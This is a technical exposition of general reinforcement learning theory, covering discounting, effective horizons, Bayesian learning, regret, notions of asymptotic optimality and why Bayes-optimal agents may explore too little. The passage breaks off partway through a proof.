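# Asymptotic optimality of exploring agents in recoverable environments

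## The setting: histories, environments, discounting and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn to act by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it does not know beforehand how the world responds to its actions, so it must learn this while its rewards already count. General reinforcement learning makes almost no assumptions about the world, so what comes next may depend on everything that has happened since the start. The theory treated here concerns whether such an agent can be asymptotically optimal, meaning that, as time goes on, the reward it can expect from the current step onwards approaches the most that any behaviour could still obtain from there. How valuable this property is depends a good deal on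 whether the environment is recoverable, meaning roughly that a late switch to the best behaviour regains almost everything that earlier mistakes lost.

Exploration makes the problem difficult because an agent that keeps to what it knows may miss something better, but it loses reward, temporarily or permanently, when it tries the unknown. Experiments with games tend to hide the risk of permanent loss. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that loses an Atari game restarts the same game, so it cannot make an irreparable mistake, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from the fall. Agents in this theory have one uninterrupted run without resets.

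### Histories, policies and environments

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations might be camera data, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

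A policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid h)$ over the next action for every history $h$. An environment $\nu$ gives a distribution $\nu(e \mid h a)$ over the next percept for every history $h$ and next action $a$. The product of these probabilities along a history is the probability of that history, and every expectation below is taken over the resulting distribution on histories. The environment class $\mathcal{M}$ is the finite or countable set of environments that the agent considers possible, and $\mu$ denotes the true one. Actions and percepts come from finite sets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any bounded rewards can be rescaled to this range without changing which policies are best.

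Most of reinforcement learning works with special cases of the environments defined above. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action, so the latest observation serves as a state and the agent can forget the rest. A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state. The reward depends only on the current action, like the payout of whichever slot machine a player picks. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has a hidden state, which changes with the agent's actions and determines the distribution of the percept, so the agent generally needs memory. Every environment is also a POMDP with infinitely many states, because the whole history can serve as the state. But the history gets longer at every step, so the agent never visits the same state twice, and this representation doesn't help algorithms that learn by averaging over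 repeated visits.

The setting does without much convenient structure because real tasks lack it. In one of Leike's examples, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. The usual MDP results also rely on ergodicity, which means that every policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time, or on the weaker property that the MDP is communicating, which means that some policy does so. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the loss of an arm as a counterexample, since no policy can undo it. An environment that contains a second learner will also in general not be an MDP, because a learning agent responds to its whole past.

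One remaining simplification is that the agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment influences the agent only through percepts. This fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world it acts in.

### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

Over an endless run the sum of rewards may be infinite, and then it no longer separates good policies from mediocre ones. The theory therefore attaches a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to the reward of step $t$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. These weights form the discount function. The weight that remains from step $t$ onwards is

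$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k ,$$

and the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right] \quad \text{if } \Gamma_t > 0 ,$$

with the value set to 0 if no weight remains.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts value on a scale from 0 to 1 at every time step. Without it, all values would shrink to zero along with the weights, and the differences in value between policies would vanish in the limit. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could reach in environment $\nu$ from the history $h_{<t}$. Under the assumptions already made, some deterministic policy attains it. The value gap is $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, where $\mu$ is the true environment and $h_{<t}$ is the history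 the agent has actually reached.

The weight $\gamma_k$ belongs to step $k$ and does not depend on when the agent plans. Hutter shows what can go wrong if it does. Suppose an agent receives only one reward in its life, of size $(k-1)/k$, at the step $k$ when it first takes a certain action. If it always plans over the current step and the next one, with equal weight on both, waiting one more step is always better. At every step it therefore plans to act at the next, and it never receives the reward. With the fixed weights $0.95^k$, the best time to act is the fifth step, and this is still true when the agent reaches that step.

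How far ahead an agent looks depends on how fast the weights fall. For a small number $\varepsilon$ the effective horizon is

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{\, k : \Gamma_{t+k} / \Gamma_t \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

the number of steps that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, describes it as the distance the agent can plan ahead while still accounting for a proportion $1-\varepsilon$ of the available return. It has a precise use in proofs: two policies that act alike for the next $H_t(\varepsilon)$ steps differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever they do afterwards.

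The table gives the effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at three ages of the agent. This horizon is the number of steps that hold 90% of the remaining weight.

| Discount function | Weight $\gamma_t$ | Remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ | Horizon at $t = 100$ | At $t = 10{,}000$ | At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.95$ | $0.95^t$ | $20 \cdot 0.95^t$ | 45 | 45 | 45 |
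| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | about 52 | about 466 | about 4,611 |
| Power (quadratic) | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/t$ | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

Geometric discounting is the standard choice in practice, and its horizon never changes. At $\gamma = 0.95$, half of the remaining weight is gone after 14 steps, and Hutter remarks that such an agent cannot plan farther than about 10 to 20 steps. For any fixed $\gamma$, some tasks need a longer horizon. For example, a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

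Under the quadratic discount the horizon is exactly $(1/\varepsilon - 1)\,t$, so the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age. Hutter compares this with people, who at the age of $k$ years perhaps plan for the next $k$. Other power discounts $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$ also give a horizon that grows linearly, with a different constant. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows growing horizons partly because humans tend to become less short-sighted with age, and partly because the growth of the horizon determines whether some kinds of asymptotically optimal agent exist.

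The subgeometric discount lies in between. Several later theorems need a discount like it, whose horizon grows without limit but more slowly than $t$. Its horizon is about $2\sqrt{t}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$. Leike's thesis and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) give the first term without the factor 2, but substituting $\Gamma_t \approx 2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ into the definition of the horizon produces that factor. The difference does not affect the theorems, which use only the horizon's rate of growth.

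### Learning by Bayes' rule

The agent begins with a prior, which assigns every environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w(\nu)$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian mixture $\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$ is the average of all the environments under these weights. After a history $h$ the weights become the posterior

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)} ,$$

where $\nu(h)$ stands for the probability of the percepts in $h$ given the actions in $h$, and $\xi(h)$ is the weighted average of these probabilities. The agent's own choices are no evidence by themselves, because the probability of choosing an action is the same under every hypothesis and cancels.

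Take a class of two environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, each with prior weight 0.5. There are two actions, safe and risky, and every reward is 0 or 1. The safe action pays 1 with probability 0.6 in both environments. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.9 in $\nu_1$ and 0.3 in $\nu_2$. The agent takes the risky action and receives 1. The weight of $\nu_1$ rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75 .$$

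The agent takes the risky action again and receives 0. The weight of $\nu_1$ falls to $0.075/(0.075 + 0.175) = 0.3$. Under the mixture, the probability that a third risky action gives a reward is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.48$, which is worse than the safe action's 0.6. If the agent takes only the safe action from here on, the posterior stays at 0.3, because both environments assign the same probability to everything it will see.

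Suppose $\nu_1$ is the true environment. The agent's estimate for the safe action is correct, but its estimate for the risky action is 0.48 instead of 0.9, and taking the safe action more times will not correct it.

The general fact behind the example is on-policy value convergence. Leike proves it for every policy $\pi$, every discount function and every true environment $\mu$ in the class:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

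The left-hand term is the Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of $\pi$, which equals the posterior-weighted average of its values in the individual environments. Since $\mu$ enters the mixture with weight $w(\mu)$, the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so any event that can happen has positive probability under $\xi$. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on the merging of opinions then implies that the forecasts of $\xi$ and $\mu$ about the entire future converge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event goes to zero. Each value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most that largest difference.

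The theorem concerns the future under $\pi$, the policy that generates the data. A Bayesian learner therefore comes to predict the results of the actions it takes, but its predictions about other actions may stay wrong forever. The posterior also need not concentrate on the true environment. The theorem is not enough to close the value gap, because the gap also depends on a policy that the agent may never have tried.

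Everything here assumes that the true environment is in the class. If it is not, Bayes' rule still gives a posterior, but the inequality that starts the proof is no longer available. Leike considers the assumption weak when the class contains all computable environments, arguing that current physical theories are computable. However, a countable class excludes models with a continuous parameter, such as a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. A smooth prior gives each single bias probability zero, so proofs that divide by the prior weight of the truth fail. Leike and colleagues leave uncountable classes to future work.

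### Regret

Value looks forward from wherever the agent happens to be. Regret keeps account from the first step. For the first $m$ steps in the true environment it is

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right],$$

the expected reward that the best policy for those $m$ steps earns beyond what the agent earns. All rewards count equally. The comparison policy $\pi'$ may use full knowledge of $\mu$, may change with $m$, and starts from an empty history, so it does not inherit the agent's mistakes. The value gap, by contrast, grants the optimal policy no better starting point than the one the agent has reached, and an agent caught in a trap can have a value gap of zero while its regret keeps growing. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero, which means that the loss per step vanishes.

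The policy with the highest discounted value can still have large regret. Suppose the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then 0, or a reward of 0.3 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first option has value $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$ and the second has value 0.3, so the optimal policy takes the first and its value gap is always zero. After 1,000 steps it has received a total reward of 10, while the second option would have given 300. Its regret is therefore 290 and grows by 0.3 with each further step.

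One of the two measures can also converge when the other does not. Hutter considers the reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average reward converges to 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value keeps oscillating between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because its horizon is fixed and eventually fits inside a single run. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon always spans many runs, so the value also converges to 1/2. Hutter proves that for any decreasing discount function with a finite sum, the long-run average reward and the limit of the discounted value are equal whenever both exist. If the horizon grows linearly or more slowly, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Leike and colleagues adapt the proof of this last result to bound regret.

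## Strong, weak and in-mean asymptotic optimality

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value gap goes to zero. Environments and policies can both be random, so the gap at step $t$, written $\Delta_t$, depends on which history the agent experiences. A sequence of random variables can go to zero in several non-equivalent ways, and the literature on general reinforcement learning uses four of them.

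| Notion | Condition as $t \to \infty$ |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| Asymptotic optimality in probability | for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_t > \varepsilon$ goes to 0 |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1 |

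A policy $\pi$ has one of these properties in an environment class $\mathcal{M}$ if the condition holds for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$, on the histories that $\pi$ produces when it acts in $\mu$. If the class had only one member, the optimal policy for that environment would qualify without having to learn anything.

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak notions for deterministic environments. They concede that the weak one looks somewhat arbitrary. They used an average because they believe an agent cannot learn the true environment without occasionally making serious errors, though only for a vanishing fraction of its life. One could ask for fewer errors, such as a number growing more slowly than $\log t$, but they chose the weakest requirement of this form that still made sense to them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) relaxes the strong notion too. It proves that its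 agent is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that the gap need only fall to within a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$.

### The comparison starts from the history reached

Both values in $\Delta_t$ start from the history the agent has reached, so past losses do not count. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step while it works and 0.2 per step once it is broken, and it cannot be repaired. If an agent breaks it at step 50, the optimal value and the agent's value are both 0.2 from step 51 onwards, so the gap stays at zero. The agent therefore satisfies all four conditions, although breaking the machine lost it more than three quarters of the reward it could have had from then on.

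Lattimore and Hutter regard this problem as unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments. In some very small classes of environments, no agent could meet a stricter standard that compared it with the history the optimal policy would have produced. For example, if one of two buttons breaks the machine, and the class contains an environment for each possibility, no agent can be sure to press the safe button first.

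### How the notions imply one another

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are the same property, because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. In one direction, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\Delta_t > \varepsilon) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]}{\varepsilon},$$

so if the expected gap goes to zero, the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ does too. In the other direction, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ except on an event of probability $P(\Delta_t > \varepsilon)$, where it is at most 1. Hence

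$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \le \varepsilon + P(\Delta_t > \varepsilon).$$

The gap is never more than 1, so if it exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.02, its expectation is at most 0.03. Without that upper bound, convergence in probability would not imply convergence in mean. For example, a quantity that equals $t$ with probability $1/t$ and is otherwise 0 goes to zero in probability, but its expectation is always 1.

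Strong optimality implies the other three. A gap that converges to zero with probability 1 also converges to zero in probability, and if a sequence goes to zero, so does its running average. Three gap sequences are enough to show that no other implications hold. In each, the gap is 1 at some steps, called bad steps, and 0 at all others.

In the scattered sequence, each step $t$ is bad with probability $1/t$, independently of the rest. The expected gap is $1/t$, so the sequence converges in mean. It doesn't converge with probability 1. The chance of no bad step after step $s$ and up to step $T$ is

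$$\prod_{k=s+1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) = \frac{s}{T},$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 there is at least one more bad step with probability 0.999, and with probability 1 the bad steps never end. They do become very rare. About 14 of the first million steps are bad on average, and the expected number up to step $t$ is at most $1 + \ln t$. By Markov's inequality, the share of bad steps at time $2^n$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $(n+1)/(\varepsilon 2^n)$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the share exceeds $\varepsilon$ at only finitely many of these times. For a step $t$ between $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$, the number of bad steps up to $t$ is no larger than the number up to $2^{n+1}$, and $t$ is at least half of $2^{n+1}$, so the share at $t$ is at most twice the share at $2^{n+1}$. The running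 average therefore goes to zero, and the scattered sequence satisfies the weak condition.

In the powers-of-two sequence, the bad steps are exactly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no randomness. Only 20 of the first million steps are bad, and the share of bad steps goes to zero, so the weak condition holds. Convergence in mean fails because the expected gap at step $2^n$ is 1 for every $n$. This sequence doesn't have many more bad steps than the scattered one, but anyone who knows the rule can name steps far in the future at which the agent will certainly do badly.

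In the block sequence, block $n \ge 1$ runs from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1} - 1$. Independently for each block, all of its steps are bad with probability $1/n$, and otherwise none are. The expected gap at each step in block $n$ is $1/n$, so the sequence converges in mean. The product from the scattered sequence, applied to blocks instead of steps, shows that with probability 1 infinitely many blocks are bad. Each block is slightly longer than everything before it, so when a bad block ends, more than half of all steps so far have been bad. The running average therefore exceeds 1/2 infinitely often, and the weak condition fails.

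| If a policy is optimal … | Strongly? | In mean? | In probability? | Weakly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In mean | no (scattered) | yes | yes | no (block) |
| In probability | no (scattered) | yes | yes | no (block) |
| Weakly | no (scattered) | no (powers of two) | no (powers of two) | yes |

If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, strong optimality and optimality in mean coincide, and only the weak notion remains separate.

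### From gap sequences to agents

Value includes future rewards, so a coming mistake lowers it some steps in advance, and real gaps do not jump between 0 and 1 like this. The patterns still occur on a smaller scale. Leike describes a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a reward of 1. The agent discounts geometrically and pulls the bad arm only at time steps that are powers of two. At each of those steps its gap is at least $1 - \gamma$, or 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.95$, so this agent is not optimal in mean. Each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps, including its effect on earlier steps, so the sum grows only logarithmically and the weak condition holds.

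Now suppose the agent in this bandit pulls the bad arm at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently at each step. It will pull the bad arm infinitely often, but its gap is never more than $1/t$, because $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ averages over the random choices that the agent has not yet made. It therefore meets the strong condition in this environment. Lattimore and Hutter write that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but they consider deterministic policies. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), the advantage of random policies is that the probability of exploring can go to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often.

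The scattered pattern returns if each toss commits the agent to two bad pulls in a row. After the first pull, the second is certain given the history, so the gap is at least $1 - \gamma$. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, although it is still optimal in mean and weakly. Such commitment matters for several agents in this theory because they explore for many steps at a time.

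Weak optimality and optimality in mean both allow infinitely many serious mistakes, as Leike and colleagues observe. Under optimality in mean, a bad stretch may take up most of the agent's life so far, provided such a stretch is improbable at any given late date. Under weak optimality, mistakes may be certain, and even occur on a schedule, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Someone who must rely on the agent on one particular day far in the future would prefer the guarantee in mean, while the weak guarantee suits someone who will judge a single long run by its average. Both guarantees imply that the expected running average of the gap goes to zero.

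Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling, an agent that acts on environments drawn at random from its posterior, weakly asymptotically optimal. But the 2016 proof they cite establishes optimality in mean and leaves weak optimality open. The block sequence shows that weak optimality does not follow from optimality in mean.

### Why there is no convergence rate

Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees are the usual standard for MDPs. An algorithm has sample complexity $C(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ at no more than $C(\varepsilon, \delta)$ steps. For geometric discounting, Leike cites a bound of the order

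$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of transitions that have non-zero probability. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for algorithms that train in a simulator, between convergence to an optimal policy in the limit and a near-optimal policy, with high confidence, after a finite number of iterations.

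Optimality in probability resembles a PAC guarantee without a bound on the time required. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ eventually stays below $\delta$. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are likely impossible in their setting because the environment class can be very large.

Let there be two actions and, for every finite string of actions $c_1 c_2 \dots c_n$, an environment in which action $c_i$ gives reward 1 at step $i$ and the other action gives 0. After step $n$, action $c_n$ always gives reward 1 and the other gives 0. This class is countable. An agent that always repeats the action that would have given reward 1 at the last step is strongly optimal in this class, since its gap is zero from step $n+1$ onwards. But averaged over all $2^n$ strings of length $n$, any policy makes $n/2$ wrong choices in expectation during the first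 $n$ steps, so it makes at least that many in expectation for at least one string. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, no bound on the number of bad steps holds for the whole class. A finite MDP avoids this because the number of transitions limits how much there is to learn.

All four notions also allow the agent to perform badly for any finite number of steps. Leike remarks that the agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first, and he sees a tension with discounting, which gives more weight to the present than to the future. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent at its first step places about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ of the total weight on everything after step 1,000, yet the guarantee concerns only the distant future.

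### Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality

Two older criteria would avoid this tension because they judge a policy by its value from the first step. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments.

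Suppose a rival $\tilde{\pi}$ does better than $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must then differ, so there is a shortest history $h'$ after which $\pi$ takes some action $\alpha$ with higher probability than $\tilde{\pi}$ does. Another environment produces the percepts of $h'$, then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent has taken the actions of $h'$ followed by $\alpha$, and 0 for ever otherwise. Here $\pi$ has the higher value. A finite list of percepts and actions specifies this environment, so it is computable and belongs to the class, and $\tilde{\pi}$ therefore does not Pareto-dominate $\pi$. The same argument applies to a policy that repeats one action for ever, so Pareto optimality doesn't separate good policies from bad ones in such a class.

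A policy is Bayes optimal if it has the highest value in the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, that is, the highest average value under the prior. This criterion distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the prior. Leike takes a deterministic Bayes-optimal agent and adds an environment in which the agent's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If a new prior gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 in proportion to the old prior, the agent's average value is at most 0.01, while a policy with a different first action reaches at least 0.99. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, is nearly Bayes optimal under some prior.

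Asymptotic optimality depends on the class of environments but not on the weights within it, because the gap must vanish in each environment separately. Leike concludes that, of the criteria he examines, only asymptotic optimality is both objective and non-trivial for general reinforcement learning.

It also carries over to the mixture. No single policy can do better in $\xi$ than a collection of policies that each suit one environment, so after any history $h$

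$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)\bigr).$$

When $\pi$ interacts with $\xi$, the expectation of the right-hand side is the prior-weighted average of the expected gaps in the individual environments. If $\pi$ is optimal in mean, this average goes to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* contains the corresponding result for strong $\varepsilon$-optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore approaches Bayes-optimal value for any positive prior, but a Bayes-optimal agent need not be asymptotically optimal.

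## How much exploration is needed, and why Bayes-optimal agents do too little

An agent explores when it takes an action that looks worse given its current beliefs in order to find out where the action leads. To be asymptotically optimal, an agent must explore often enough and for long enough each time. In large environment classes, Bayes-optimal agents explore less than this, so they need not be asymptotically optimal.

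### Exploring for a whole horizon, infinitely often

Leike demonstrates the minimum amount of exploration needed with a class of environments that have two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, $\beta$ always gives a reward of $\varepsilon/2$ and $\alpha$ always gives 0. For each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the class also contains an environment $\nu_k$, which is identical except that an agent that takes $\alpha$ for $n$ steps in a row, starting at step $k$ or later, reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. Here $n$ is the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ at the step $t$ when the agent starts taking $\alpha$, and the agent receives no reward during those $n$ steps.

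For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n$ is 45. Always taking $\beta$ has a value of 0.05. If the 45th step along the path already gives a reward of 1, setting out on an open path has a value of $0.95^{44} \approx 0.105$.

Suppose that an agent in $\nu_\infty$ completes no run of 45 $\alpha$s that starts at step $T$ or later. In $\nu_T$ it would receive the same rewards and therefore take the same actions. It would earn at most 0.05 per step while a value of 0.105 was available, so its gap would stay above 0.05 forever and it would fail all four notions of asymptotic optimality. To be optimal in every $\nu_T$, the agent must therefore complete full runs infinitely often in $\nu_\infty$. An agent that turns back after 44 steps learns nothing about the path, however often it tries. The argument extends to random policies. If full runs eventually stop with positive probability, then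 for some $T$ there is a positive probability that none starts at step $T$ or later, and that probability is the same in $\nu_T$.

Leike's general explanation is that the environment may change after the agent has stopped exploring, and that the value of an untried policy depends on everything that happens within the effective horizon. Exploration on this scale sacrifices a lot of reward if there is nothing to find. In $\nu_\infty$, a run of 45 zeros lowers the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.05 to about 0.005.

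### The impossibility theorems of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter prove three theorems about this conflict for the class of all deterministic computable environments, in which a program can compute each percept from the history and the action. They define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so the theorems do not apply to policies that make random choices.

| What does not exist in this class | Discount function |
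|---|---|
| A deterministic policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal | any computable one |
| A deterministic policy, computable or not, that is weakly asymptotically optimal | $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ |
| A deterministic computable policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal | any |

The proof of the theorem on strong optimality starts with an environment $\mu$ in which the action "up" gives 1/2 and the action "down" gives 0. If a policy goes down for a block of steps that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the block is at most 3/8, compared with an optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often, and never after some step $T$. A second environment $\nu$ gives the same rewards as $\mu$ until the agent goes down for such a block after step $T$. From the last step of the block onwards, "down"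 gives 1. Since the policy never completes a block after $T$, it receives the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and takes the same actions. Its value is at most 1/2, while going down at every step has a value of at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ onwards. The environment $\nu$ is in the class because $T$ is a fixed number and the length of the block is computable. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the block is six steps long.

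This argument does not rule out a random policy. Let the agent go down at step $t \ge 3$ with probability $1/\ln t$, independently of earlier steps, and go up otherwise, until it finds that "down" gives 1. For any fixed $n$, the probability of going down at least once in the next $n$ steps is at most about $n/\ln t$, which goes to zero, so the policy's gap in $\mu$ goes to zero. But six downs in a row starting at step $t$ have probability about $1/(\ln t)^6$. The sum of these probabilities is infinite even over every sixth starting step, so with probability 1 the agent eventually completes the block and discovers the reward in $\nu$. The policy is therefore strongly optimal in both environments. Cohen and colleagues later constructed a random policy that is strongly optimal far more generally.

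Exploration is harder for far-sighted agents because it has to last longer. Under the discount $1/(t(t+1))$, the steps from $t$ to $2t$ carry about half of the weight that remains at step $t$. Let $\mu$ give 1/2 for "up" and 1/4 for "down", and suppose a policy goes down from step $t$ to step $2t$. For the first half of this stretch, its value is more than 1/16 below the optimum, so the average gap over the first $2t$ steps is more than 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore explore in this way only finitely often. As before, Lattimore and Hutter add an environment that differs from $\mu$ only if the agent explores in this way again, after which "down" always gives 1. In that environment, always going down has a value of about 5/8 and the policy has at most 1/2, so a gap of about 1/8 remains at every late step.

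They proved this for only one discount function and expected it to generalise. Leike cites the generalisation from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal over all computable environments unless $H_t(\varepsilon)/t$ goes to zero for every $\varepsilon$. If the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, each exploration takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the running average of the gap cannot converge to zero. A random policy such as Thompson sampling can still be optimal in mean, which allows long bad stretches if they are improbable.

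Under geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for any countable class of deterministic environments. The agent keeps the class as a list and normally follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that fits the history. At step $t$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$, choosing between its two actions by coin toss for about $\ln t$ steps. On average it spends roughly 100 of the first million steps exploring.

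The agent never returns to an environment it has rejected, and it never moves past the true one on the list, so it eventually settles on one environment. Suppose that the optimal policy for this environment had an average gap in the true environment that did not go to zero. Infinitely many bursts would then start at steps with a substantial gap. In each late enough burst, the coin tosses would have the same positive probability of matching the best actions for a whole effective horizon. With probability 1, some burst would eventually match them and produce a percept that is impossible in the environment the agent settled on. The agent would then reject that environment, which is a contradiction, so the average gap must go to zero. The proof works however small the probability of a match is, so the agent may be extremely slow. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the bursts reach a length of 45 steps only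 around step $3.5 \times 10^{19}$, and 45 coin tosses all come out right about once in $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ attempts.

This agent doesn't need randomness. Lattimore and Hutter can replace the tosses with a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness, which makes the policy deterministic but incomputable.

A deterministic policy that is weakly optimal in every computable environment must itself be incomputable. Given a computable policy, let the environment give a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because the policy is. The policy earns nothing in it, although a reward of 1 is available at every step, so the gap is always 1. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. They also point out that the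 environment in this proof is roughly as complex as the agent itself, which may be rare unless the environment contains another learner. For smaller classes, their own agent can run on a computer with a random number generator if a program can list the class and every environment in it is computable. One such class is the finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

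A Bayes-optimal agent explores whenever it expects, under its own beliefs, to gain more from exploring than it loses. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that this is not enough to make AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments under a prior that favours short programs, weakly asymptotically optimal, which disproved a conjecture of Hutter's. Leike states the result for every class that contains all computable environments and every prior that gives each of them a positive weight. For any Bayes-optimal policy $\pi$, the class contains an environment where the value gap is exactly 1/2 from some step onwards.

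The proof starts with a deterministic environment $\mu$. In its home state, action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and the agent stays where it is. Taking action $\alpha$ at step $t$ leads into a corridor that gives no reward for $H_t(1/t)$ steps and then returns the agent to the home state. The agent therefore gains nothing from $\alpha$ in $\mu$. Suppose, for contradiction, that the Bayes-optimal agent takes $\alpha$ infinitely often.

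1. Whenever the agent is about to enter the corridor at step $t$, its true value $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ is at most $1/t$, since the unrewarded steps carry all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining weight.
2. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's estimate $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$ approaches its true value. At late visits to the corridor the estimate must therefore be below $w(\mu)/2$, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu$. Because $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal, the estimate equals $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$.
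3. The environment $\mu$ assigns probability 1 to the percepts the agent has received, and the mixture assigns them at most 1. The posterior weight of $\mu$ is therefore never lower than its prior weight.
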